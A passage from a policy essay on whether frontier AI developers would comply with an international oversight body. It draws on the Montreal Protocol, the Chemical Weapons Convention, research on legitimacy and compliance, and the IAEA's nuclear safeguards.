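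European producers were more cautious. They still sold CFCs for spray cans, and they suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough with substitutes. At first they accepted only limits that left room for some growth, although in the long run they also stood to profit from the market for substitutes. Profit may not have been DuPont's only motive. The company had promised in the 1970s to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and in 1986 its own scientists concluded that growing production would cause significant ozone loss.

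The protocol gave countries reasons to join as well. It bans members from trading CFCs, and products that contain them, with nonmembers. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to nonmembers shrank as more countries joined, until those still outside had little choice but to join. According to Barrett, the threat of the ban was enough, and members never had to impose it. Rich countries also paid compliance costs for poorer ones, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007.

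Negotiators had also intended to ban products made using CFCs that didn't contain them, but gave up the idea after experts judged it infeasible. The import rule that Trager and colleagues propose resembles this abandoned ban more than the one that worked, because a car designed with the help of an uncertified AI model looks the same as any other car.

Frontier developers have no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. DuPont gave up a product that made little money for one that promised to make more. A developer that has to hold back its best model gives up what may be its most valuable product and can offer customers only an older one. The comparison works better for safety standards, because a company that already pays for thorough testing gains if its competitors have to pay for it too.

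### Chemical companies and inspections

In 1997, large American chemical companies supported a treaty that would let international inspectors into their plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but some of their ingredients also go into ordinary products such as medicines, so the inspectors have to check civilian factories. Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, testified in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) and brought a letter of support from the association's board, signed by executives of companies including DuPont, Dow and Monsanto.

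The treaty would require little of most companies. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 plant sites to file declarations, more than 90 percent of them on a simple three-page form. It expected inspectors to make routine visits to about 40 commercial sites a year. The industry had helped write the inspection rules, including the protections for trade secrets, and had tested them in trials.

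Staying out could have cost exporters more, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't ratified it. The association estimated that these restrictions could put $600 million of sales at risk each year, and the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention used that figure in *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Both groups wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty, so the estimate may be high. Even if it was right, $600 million was only about 1 percent of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports.

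Smaller companies had less to gain. Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee and opposed the treaty, quoted Donald Rumsfeld's argument that regulation keeps smaller competitors out of the market because big companies handle it so much better. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical worried that inspectors would learn the company's production methods. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave some support to that fear by describing a mock inspection in which samples taken outside a rocket propellant building revealed classified information about the production process inside. AI companies could reasonably worry that inspectors would learn how they train their models.

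Webber told the senators that the treaty was "the right thing to do." The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the industry might instead be hoping to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. The hearing doesn't show which motive mattered most to the companies, but the trade restrictions were a real prospect, because enough countries had already ratified the treaty for it to take effect that month with or without the United States. The Senate approved it nine days after the hearing. An AI treaty that left out the United States would cover much less of the industry, so American developers would have less to fear from staying outside.

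### When the benefits end

The main objection to relying on self-interest is that developers who defer because of the benefits will stop when the benefits end. In the example, full coverage leaves an honest member $7 billion better off after its costs. If a developer nears a breakthrough and expects to earn more than that outside, it will leave, probably just as its model becomes most dangerous.

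Advocates can reply that a developer which refuses one order risks losing all the other benefits of membership. The developer in the example with no outside earnings would accept a delay costing up to $7 billion to remain a member, even if it thought the order was a mistake. The leader that could earn $4 billion outside would accept a delay costing up to $3 billion, which is less reassuring but still more than it would accept if membership brought no benefits.

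Membership can also change what is profitable. Once DuPont had invested in substitutes, anyone still selling cheap CFCs threatened its new business, so it had a reason to want the rules enforced. Barrett stresses that the Montreal limits were permanent and aimed to change the technology, while Kyoto's lasted only five years. An AI developer that had spent heavily on secure data centers and safety testing might likewise want the body to pursue rivals that hadn't. The chemical industry's support for the weapons treaty has proved fairly durable. In 2008, more than a decade after the treaty took effect, the industry's global association, ICCA, still strongly backed it.

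This reply is convincing for ordinary changes in profit, but a frontier developer might believe that leaving would give it a permanent lead over every competitor, which no chemical company could have gained. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a key state could set off a cascade, at least in the version of their plan that makes trade restrictions a condition of certification. The earlier example with two leaders shows how this might happen. If one leader quits, coverage falls from 100 to 67 percent. The other leader needs more than 70 percent to stay, so it leaves too. The smaller developers remain in a regime that covers a third of the industry, which is barely enough to keep them in.

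## The case for legitimacy

A developer that stays in an oversight regime only for its benefits has a reason to leave when it nears a breakthrough. Advocates of legitimacy argue that the developer could still be motivated to stay if it believed the oversight body had a right to decide. A developer with that belief would wait out a six-month delay even if inspectors could never detect an early launch and waiting meant losing its lead.

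This only requires companies to pursue profit within the rules, not to become selfless. Most companies already accept some rules as limits on what they will do. For example, managers who want higher profits don't normally calculate whether burning down a competitor's warehouse would be worth the risk.

### How an outside rule takes hold

Hurd calls the process internalization. An actor adopts a standard that someone else set, and its idea of its own interests changes to fit. Parents attempt this when they tell a child to do something "because I said so," without a bribe or a threat.

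Medical research shows how a profession can come to accept oversight. In 1974, after the press revealed that government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades, Congress required institutions with federal research funding to have ethics boards review experiments on people. Researchers still complain about the paperwork, but few would now plan an experiment on patients without approval, even one they were sure was harmless.

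Something similar could happen at an AI company. At first it would run the required tests because it had to. Then it would hire people to run them, and it would build the body's thresholds into its engineering procedures. New employees would arrive who had never worked any other way. Eventually a manager who wanted to skip a test would have to explain why.

Hurd thinks most social structures begin in coercion or self-interest and may acquire legitimacy later, so advocates needn't claim that developers would see the body as legitimate from the start. The harder problem is time, because although legitimacy reduces the need for enforcement in the long run, Hurd concedes that it takes more resources than coercion in the short run. Ethics boards had decades to become normal, but frontier developers may release several models in a year.

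### What could make a body legitimate

In *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990), the international lawyer Thomas Franck asked why states obey most international rules although nobody enforces them. He argued that states are more likely to comply with a rule when they believe it came about through the right process. It helps if the rule is clear, carries recognized signs of authority, treats similar cases alike, and follows accepted procedures for making rules.

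A limit of 10^26 operations on AI training runs is clear, but it would restrict a harmless run just above the limit and miss a dangerous one just below it. Franck warned that simple rules lose respect when their results look absurd. More flexible rules avoid this problem, but they need an interpreter whom everyone trusts.

According to *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019), people may judge a rule-making institution by its procedures or its results, and in either case they may care whether it is democratic, competent or fair. An AI oversight body could publish its decisions and give affected countries a say in them. It could hire the best evaluators, decide quickly, and put American and Chinese models through the same tests.

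Some of these qualities are difficult to combine. Many of the people who know most about testing frontier models work for frontier developers, so a body that hires for expertise may look partial. A body that gives every country a vote may be slow. Good results are also hard to demonstrate, because nobody can observe an accident that a delay prevented.

The political scientists Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn distinguish an institution's authority, its right to make decisions in some area, from its legitimacy, the perception that it exercises that right appropriately. Companies and governments have little reason to question the legitimacy of a body that only publishes advice. If the body can hold back a product worth billions, they have much more reason to ask who gave it that power and how it uses it.

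Whether a body deserves to be obeyed is a separate, moral question. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), argue that an institution can have a right to rule without being perfectly just. Among other things, it must keep the consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and be open enough for outsiders to check its conduct. An AI body could meet this standard without China's consent, but that wouldn't convince anyone in Beijing that it was legitimate.

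Scherz's *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!* examines a different standard, proposed by the philosopher Joseph Raz, under which an authority is legitimate if its subjects would act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by relying on their own judgment. An oversight body might pass this test if it saw confidential results from every developer and could spot dangers that no single company knew about. Scherz objects that people reasonably disagree about what ought to be done, so an authority also has to be justified to them through a process that treats them as equals. Scherz also argues that a state can claim immunity only for matters that affect nobody else. That would leave little room to claim it for AI whose accidents could cross borders.

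### Evidence from ordinary law

The best-known evidence that people obey authorities they consider legitimate comes from Chicago. *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990) reports a 1984 telephone survey that asked 1,575 residents what they thought of the police and courts and how often they broke the law. Interviewers spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Those who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to comply. Residents cared less about winning their own cases than about whether officials were neutral and honest, listened to them and treated them with respect.

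Personal morality mattered too, but it can't help much when people see nothing wrong in what the law forbids. Tyler's later summary, *Obeying the Law in America*, gives copying software and illegal parking as examples. A developer that considers its model safe would likewise see nothing wrong in releasing it, so a body that ordered a delay would have to rely on its perceived right to do so.

Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, praises Tyler's data but points out that several causal explanations could fit them. The findings may also apply mainly to stable, prosperous democracies. Hamilton writes that fair procedures can gain authorities time, but perhaps not when citizens are short of food. Fair procedures may likewise do little to persuade a company that is about to lose its lead.

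Later research has generally supported the link between legitimacy and compliance, but it is less clear that officials can get people to comply by treating them better. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* finds little evidence that efforts to police fairly substantially improve cooperation. *Procedural justice and legal compliance* finds no good evidence that fairer treatment changes behavior by changing beliefs about legitimacy.

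Chicago residents were also deciding for themselves about minor offenses, whereas release decisions are made by a company. Steven Blader and Tyler describe two studies of employees in an article for NYU Stern. In the first, 540 employees of a multinational bank reported how often they followed company rules, including when nobody would know. Their belief in management's legitimacy and the fit between their own values and the company's predicted this better than monitoring and punishment did. In the second study, of employees across the United States, monitoring and punishment had more influence on reported ordinary compliance, but legitimacy and shared values still had more influence on whether employees followed rules unobserved.

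These results support the claim that people who see an authority as legitimate obey it even when no one is watching, but the authority here was the employees' own employer. In one survey item, employees rated how strongly they agreed that disobeying a supervisor was seldom justified. An engineer who strongly agrees might help launch a model early if a supervisor says to, even against an international body's orders.

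In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018) studied decisions closer to the one a developer would face. They gave American environmental managers short stories about a manager who breaks the law and asked how likely they would be to do the same. Only about 12 percent of the people they contacted took part. Belief in legitimacy had little effect on most answers, and it didn't predict whether managers would release toxic waste or mislabel it. But managers who thought people should obey even laws they consider wrong said they were less likely to ignore a regulator's order.

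That exception is encouraging for an oversight body, because an order to delay would also come from a regulator. However, Rorie and colleagues found that legitimacy and fair treatment mattered only to managers who dealt with regulators directly. Under the certification plan of Trager and colleagues, companies would mostly deal with their national regulator. This arrangement protects trade secrets, but companies might feel little obligation to the international body.

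### What people want from international bodies

Experiments can test which features of an international organization give people confidence in it. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in 2016. Some first read a favorable statement, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and everyone then rated their confidence from 0 to 10. All six kinds of statement raised average confidence, by between 0.26 and 0.53 points. Statements about the International Monetary Fund had the largest effects, while none of those about the UN's climate work had a statistically significant effect.

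Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, tested several features at once. In May 2019, about 2,000 people in the United States and about 2,000 in Germany compared pairs of invented organizations whose features varied at random, and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 9. The table shows how much changing each feature affected the rating.

| Change in the organization | United States | Germany |
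|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say, instead of only powerful countries | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| Decision-making is public instead of confidential | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| Decisions benefit all countries equally instead of some more than others | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| It solves most important problems instead of few | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| It has extensive instead of limited power over members | −0.22 | −0.18 |

Extensive power lowered confidence, but openness raised it by about twice as much. An earlier experiment by Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), also in Germany and the United States, found that giving a global environmental body more authority did not significantly reduce its perceived legitimacy on average. Public opinion therefore doesn't seem to rule out a body with real powers. Secrecy may be a bigger problem, since inspectors would have to keep much of what they learn about frontier models confidential.

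The most recent evidence on AI comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between proposals for regulating AI. A proposal that put safety ahead of innovation had a 12-point advantage. International regulation beat national regulation by only about 3 points. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Support for international regulation was therefore weakest in the two countries that host most frontier developers.

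Lundgren and Tallberg measured which rules people would choose, while the other experiments mostly measured confidence. Neither is the same as believing that a body ought to be obeyed. Someone might trust an organization and still not want their employer to give up $1 billion on its orders.

### Who inside a company would have to believe

Researchers are probably the most receptive group. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They reported high trust in international and scientific organizations to shape AI in the public interest, but only moderate trust in most Western technology companies. Only 17 percent of those contacted responded, and the survey predates today's race between frontier developers, so current staff may feel differently.

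Employees who accept the oversight body's authority could affect whether a company obeys an order to delay a release. Suppose tests uncover a fault. A researcher who accepts that authority reports the fault fully instead of describing it as vaguely as the rules allow. When the body orders a delay, the head of safety refuses to sign off on an early launch. The chief executive can overrule that decision, but would have to find someone else to sign and might lose staff who are hard to replace. If the company launches anyway, someone may tell the inspectors.

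Even a few employees who see the body as legitimate could therefore change the decisions of executives who do not. In the earlier deterrence example, a developer would still cheat if 25 percent of cheats were punished, but not if more than 30 percent were. A handful of employees willing to report a breach could raise the rate above that threshold.

Executives decide on releases but also answer for the company's revenue, so they are less likely to defer out of conviction alone. Directors have a legal reason to comply if the host state has turned the order into law. Under Delaware corporate law, which governs many American companies, directors may not knowingly have a company break the law, even if they expect a profit. A director who thinks little of the international body may still accept the authority of American courts. Investors could press a company to obey if they saw defiance as a sign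 of bad management, but they would usually be judging the risk to their money.

Formal power inside a company can also prove weak. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days, after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Employees who believed in an oversight body might use the same threat to enforce a delay. If they thought the delay would ruin the company or the value of their shares, they could equally use it against a board that wanted to obey.

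### The sceptical case

The political scientist Stephen Krasner doubts that shared beliefs restrain states when much is at stake. In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), he argues that rulers profess the principle that states should not interfere in one another's internal affairs, but violate it when they have the power and a good enough reason. After the First World War, for instance, the victorious powers made Poland and other new states sign treaties protecting minorities, but accepted no such obligations at home. Governments could likewise praise an AI oversight body in speeches while quietly exempting their own leading developer.

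Hurd uses the same principle of sovereignty as evidence for legitimacy. Most states take it for granted most of the time, which is hard to explain if they constantly calculate whether to break it. The excuses governments make for breaking rules may also be evidence, because a government that thought a rule had no force wouldn't need to justify itself. This argument reasonably supports the claim that legitimacy influences everyday conduct, but it is less helpful for frontier AI, where a single violation could do lasting harm.

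The deterrence example roughly illustrates the difference. When inspectors punished a quarter of cheats, the expected penalty fell $1 billion short of what cheating was worth. Executives who would rather lose $1 billion than defy the body would still comply. If cheating brought in $100 billion, the same $20 billion penalty would fall roughly $90 billion short, even if inspectors punished half of all cheats. Advocates would object that a person who has internalized a rule doesn't do this calculation. Some people are like that, but a regime would need them to be in charge of every leading developer.

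Competition makes this less likely. A chief executive who accepts a costly delay may lose customers, then investors, and then their job. Employees who object to a launch may resign or lose influence, leaving colleagues who object less. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

Leike joined Anthropic that same month, which suggests a partial reply. People who leave one developer can strengthen the case for caution at another, as long as some developers want to hire them. An oversight body would also weaken the pressure that drives them out, since a delay is much less of a disadvantage when rivals face the same rules. Many people who believe in paying taxes would stop if they thought nobody else paid, and developers' belief in deferring to the body may likewise depend on whether they think their rivals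 defer. That belief would then be fragile when inspectors can't show that rivals are complying.

### Who pays and who leads

People outside the country and companies that set up the body would also have to see it as legitimate. Industry funding is attractive because developers have the money and expertise, but it gives others a reason to suspect that developers are buying lenient rules. A compulsory fee, set by a formula no company can change, should raise less suspicion than donations a company could withdraw after an unwelcome decision.

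Public attitudes toward industry-made rules vary by country. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms to rules developed by governments, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Americans, Britons, Chinese and Germans preferred government rules. An industry-run body might therefore face more public resistance in the United States and China than in some countries with no frontier developers.

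Leadership by one country creates a different problem, because other countries may see the body as less legitimate. Research by Tana Johnson, cited by Dellmuth and colleagues, found that organizations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states a special say. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) warns that powerful countries can dominate the agenda or withdraw. It counts 118 UN members that took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven members that took part in all of them. A standards body based on the American proposals would therefore start with less perceived legitimacy abroad.

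ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's domain names, shows that other countries may cooperate with a body even when they object to how it is controlled. Companies that sell and manage domain names supply most of its income, and until 2016 it did some of its central work under a contract with the US government. Russia and China objected and wanted governments to have more control through the UN, but they kept using the system because leaving would have cut them off from much of the internet. Their cooperation is therefore little evidence that they considered ICANN legitimate. A developer that ignored a foreign AI body would not face the same immediate loss.

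An oversight body might still have to give the United States and China special seats to persuade them to join. That could be a sensible bargain at first, because those two governments have authority over most frontier developers. But the rules would become harder to enforce if companies later moved training runs to countries that had no say in them and saw no reason to enforce them.

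## What a high rate of compliance proves

The records of older institutions could help show whether fear, advantage or conviction keeps members obedient. Many of those records show high compliance, but a high rate can mean either that a rule restrains members or that it requires nothing they weren't already doing. So even if the international lawyer Louis Henkin was right that nations keep almost all of their international obligations "almost all of the time," that wouldn't show that an AI oversight body could manage with little power to punish violators.

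### The managerial school

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two lawyers who had served in the US government, set out the optimistic view in *On Compliance* (1993). They concede that nobody has tested Henkin's claim, and they doubt that anyone could. Iraq, for instance, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate. Chayes and Chayes instead assume that states tend to comply, and argue that this assumption is plausible.

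Governments have limited time, so officials usually follow an existing rule instead of weighing its costs again. States help write the treaties they join and can refuse to sign, so the rules serve some of their interests. Officials also feel bound by agreements. Governments spend years arguing over a treaty's wording, which would make little sense if they expected everyone to ignore it.

If states generally mean to comply, most breaches need an explanation other than deliberate cheating. Sometimes the rule is unclear. World trade rules banned import quotas, so when American steelmakers wanted protection, the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own exports "voluntarily." Lawyers could argue about whether this broke the rules. Sometimes a government lacks the means to comply. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members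 had fully reported their use of CFCs, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to collect the figures. Large economic changes also take time, so a member that means to comply can appear to be cheating if compliance is measured too early.

Punishment does little about these causes. Chayes and Chayes recommend technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and more openness about what each member is doing. If a government still doesn't comply, the others press it to explain itself until it runs out of excuses. Chayes and Chayes think this worked with a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. A 1972 treaty on missile defense required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, but this one was about 700 kilometers from the nearest border. Soviet officials maintained for years that it tracked objects in space,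 then admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

A treaty can also survive many breaches. Drivers on American highways average perhaps 10 miles an hour over the limit, and the police seem to accept that. The United States stayed in the missile defense treaty throughout the radar dispute because the breach did not threaten the basic bargain. An AI regime could likewise tolerate late safety reports, but a single secret training run might defeat its purpose.

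The managerial argument fits some of the problems an AI oversight body would face. A developer and a regulator could honestly disagree about whether a safety case is adequate, and a small country's regulator may have nobody who can test a frontier model. But the United States and China have plenty of experts. Some of the successes Chayes and Chayes describe also involved threats. Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions, and the United States linked progress on future arms agreements to the Krasnoyarsk radar.

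### The enforcement school

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but think it proves much less than it seems to. They compare treaties to a school orchestra that still makes very few mistakes after a 75 percent cut in rehearsals. A school board member concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Governments can likewise choose commitments that are easy to keep.

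A high rate of compliance doesn't show a treaty's depth of cooperation, which Downs and colleagues define as how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose every frontier developer already spends a month testing each model. A rule requiring a month of tests would have perfect compliance but no depth. An order to wait six months would be deep for a company that was ready to launch, and the company's perfect record on testing wouldn't show whether it would wait.

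The argument starts from the premise that states avoid treaties they expect to break, so most of the treaties they sign are shallow. A member gains little by breaking a shallow treaty, so mild punishment is enough to deter cheating. Deeper treaties need heavier punishment because, although they offer larger benefits, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. Success with shallow treaties therefore can't show that deep ones would work without enforcement.

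Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two trading countries that both start with tariffs of 100 percent. If one breaks an agreement to cut tariffs, the other raises its own for a set number of periods. With the values they chose, a threat of two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. But even a threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. In the earlier deterrence example, the penalty also had to grow with what a developer could gain by cheating.

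Arms control fits the pattern that Downs and colleagues expect. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent, which was compatible with both sides' existing plans. Downs and colleagues also doubt the depth of the Montreal Protocol, because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. Barrett, who later treated the protocol as a success, wrote in 1994 that it might not have improved much on what countries would have done anyway. That criticism applies better to the original target, a 50 percent cut, than to the complete phaseout that members agreed to in 1990.

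When treaties required more, some states cheated deliberately. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 percent larger than it had announced. Unclear treaty wording and lack of skill do not explain this well.

Both schools can claim support from the rules on oil pollution by tankers. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but they had trouble checking, and discharges stayed far above the limit. In 1978 they began requiring new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all complied. Chayes and Chayes emphasize that officials could easily check the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that officials could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right, because the threat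 of detention depended on officials being able to check. An AI rule about equipment, such as a requirement for chips that meter their own use, might also be easier to enforce than a limit on what developers do with ordinary chips.

Downs and colleagues concede that a few deep treaties have needed little enforcement, and that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Their model also applies only where members gain by cheating. Developers that all want a common format for safety reports have little reason to abandon it, but a developer that has to hold back its best model has a strong reason to cheat.

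*Dispute Settlement as Rule Clarification or Enforcement?* (Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer, 2010), a later study of WTO disputes from 1995 to 2006, gives the enforcement school some support. If unclear rules were the main problem, a ruling should have settled the complicated disputes, but these often escalated further. Disputes were also harder to settle when powerful domestic interests were involved. Sattler and colleagues conclude that the managerial view is "probably too optimistic."

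### What signing a treaty changes

Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a member would have done without the treaty. Researchers can compare members with nonmembers, but the two groups may have differed before anyone joined, a problem known as a selection effect. Suppose six of ten developers already delay any model that fails a safety test, and only those six join an oversight body. Every member then delays models that fail and no nonmember does, even though the body has changed nothing.

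A well-studied example is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Governments that accept it promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons published a study of up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of yearly observations, and nonsignatories in 76 percent. Some of this gap reflected other differences between the countries, such as their economic conditions. After adjusting for those she could measure, Simmons still found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

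In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein used the same data to show that much of the change came before countries signed. In the four years before signing, the share of these countries with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. The IMF usually urged governments to sign only after they had removed most or all of their restrictions. A government committed to open markets was therefore more likely both to sign and to keep its promise, and statistics don't measure that commitment directly.

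To allow for hidden causes like this, von Stein estimated the decision to sign and the decision to restrict payments together. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, signing still made it 13 percentage points less likely to bring them back. By the second year, the effect had almost disappeared. Selection accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the effect estimated with the standard method.

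Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that already intend to comply and make it harder for them to change their minds. They traced most of the disagreement to other technical choices, such as how each model handled time. When they removed the correction for selection from von Stein's model, the first-year effect rose only from about 10 to 14 points.

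Simmons and Hopkins then matched signatories with similar nonsignatories that had restricted payments equally often in the previous four years. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, though the 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 4 to 43 points. Matching only accounts for differences that researchers have measured, so part of that gap may reflect an unmeasured commitment to open markets.

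Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, re-examined the dispute with a method that allows for hidden causes but makes fewer rigid assumptions. They found that selection was real and that the treaty also restrained its members. The restraint was weaker but lasted much longer than Simmons's first study suggested.

Some of the treaty's effect therefore seems real, although its estimated size depends heavily on the method. Selection can also be useful, because, as von Stein argues, demanding entry requirements can keep out governments that don't intend to comply. A developer that opened its data centers to inspectors before joining an AI regime would give its rivals some reason to trust it. But von Stein also concludes that signing did little to restrain a state once the conditions that led it to sign had changed, and a developer's conditions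 would change a great deal if it neared a breakthrough.

### Looking for motives

Even when a rule changes behavior, compliance alone doesn't reveal the motive. Hurd describes five ways to look for legitimacy and considers all of them imperfect. The table shows how each might apply to an order to delay a model for six months.

| Evidence | What it might look like | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
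| Compliance rate | Developers obey nearly every order | Fear or self-interest could produce the same rate |
| Reasons for complying | Executives explain that the body had a right to decide | They may want to look like good citizens, or hide a commercial motive |
| Excuses for breaches | A developer launches early but insists that the order didn't cover its model | The excuse may be lip service, and there is no agreed amount that would prove respect |
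| Defense by others | Governments and rival companies support the body when a member attacks it | They may be protecting their own benefits or responding to threats |
| Elimination of other explanations | A developer obeys although it faces no penalty and would earn more by launching | It may expect a benefit that outsiders have missed |

The Krasnoyarsk radar shows why excuses are hard to interpret. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space instead of claiming a right to ignore the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which suggests that they felt some need to stay within the rules. But an open breach could have endangered future arms agreements, so self-interest would also explain the excuse.

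Hurd mainly relies on ruling out other explanations, which works best when they make clear predictions. A member that obeys out of fear should cheat when inspectors aren't watching, and one that obeys for profit should stop when the rule becomes too expensive. If a member does neither, legitimacy becomes more plausible. Hurd adds that fear and self-interest are as hard to prove as legitimacy, so neither should be the default explanation.

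### Questions for the IAEA, the WTO and ICAO

A high rate of compliance proves less when the rule required little change. A country that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up little by admitting IAEA inspectors, and one whose airlines already fly safely can earn a good ICAO audit score without changing much. The most useful cases are those where a government had to abandon something it wanted or pay for something it would not otherwise have bought.

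An overall compliance rate doesn't show which members obeyed when it was against their interests, and it usually gives every member equal weight. If 19 of 20 AI developers obey a limit and the other one owns a third of the world's frontier capacity, the compliance rate is 95 percent even though the limit doesn't restrain a third of that capacity. The fact that small states gave in to a threat is also weak evidence that the same threat would work on the United States or China.

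A powerful member that lost a dispute might have changed its policy, accepted a penalty and kept the policy, or stopped the institution from working. If it changed its policy to avoid retaliation, that supports coercion as the explanation, and if it did so to keep the benefits of membership, that supports self-interest. The best evidence for legitimacy would be a great power that followed a decision it thought was wrong and against its interests, when it had little to fear from refusing and little to gain from obeying.

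## Do threats secure inspections? The IAEA's record

Nearly every country lets the IAEA check its nuclear material, but only a handful have had to choose between inspections and a bomb they wanted. Other governments have tried to get inspectors into those countries with sanctions, aid, threats of war, and air strikes. Their attempts are the nearest thing to a test of whether coercion could get inspectors into an AI data center.

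### How safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliges members without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state then declares all its nuclear material and describes the design of each facility that will hold any. The current rule, modified Code 3.1, requires it to send the first details of a new facility as soon as it decides to build. The original rule normally let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains, and by then a plant could be almost finished.

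Each facility also keeps accounts. Inspectors compare these with what they find on site, and call any difference material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find only 107 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Small differences are normal, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes. The IAEA looks for the loss of a "significant quantity," roughly enough for one bomb, which it sets at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. At a large plant, measurement error alone can exceed this amount. A plant that separates 7,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could be off by 70 kg, enough for almost nine bombs. Inspectors therefore also seal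 containers, install cameras and take samples.

IAEA inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). If they find a problem, the Director General reports it to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board votes that a state is not complying with its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's statute requires the Board to report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force.

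National law gives IAEA inspectors access to the companies that run reactors, and it would do the same for inspectors in most designs for an AI body. In Japan, for example, operators report their nuclear material to the national regulator, and a statute lets IAEA inspectors enter their premises. An operator that turned inspectors away would break Japanese law.

### The nuclear bargain

States accept inspections partly because they get something in return. The NPT promises its members access to civil nuclear technology, and the IAEA helps them with reactor safety, cancer treatment and crop breeding. Since 1992, the main nuclear exporters have also refused to sell reactors and fuel to most countries that don't accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

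The treaty doesn't require safeguards in the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China, which it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1967. In return for keeping their weapons, they promised to negotiate toward disarmament. All five have volunteered some civilian facilities for safeguards, and the IAEA chooses a few of these to inspect. The United States made its offer in 1967, when West Germany, Japan and others feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The offer excludes anything with direct significance for national security.

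Ordinary compliance is high. In 2024, the IAEA made more than 3,000 field checks and reached a conclusion about the nuclear material in 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 are probably the 15 states that, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, still use an outdated agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about such states, so their omission need not mean defiance. But most of the 175 never wanted a bomb, so their cooperation is weak evidence that threats secure inspections.

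South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled before the country joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors arrived that year, but the government didn't tell them about the bombs until March 1993, when de Klerk announced the former program and invited the IAEA to visit any site. Its inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to reconstruct years of uranium production, and found no sign that South Africa had withheld any material.

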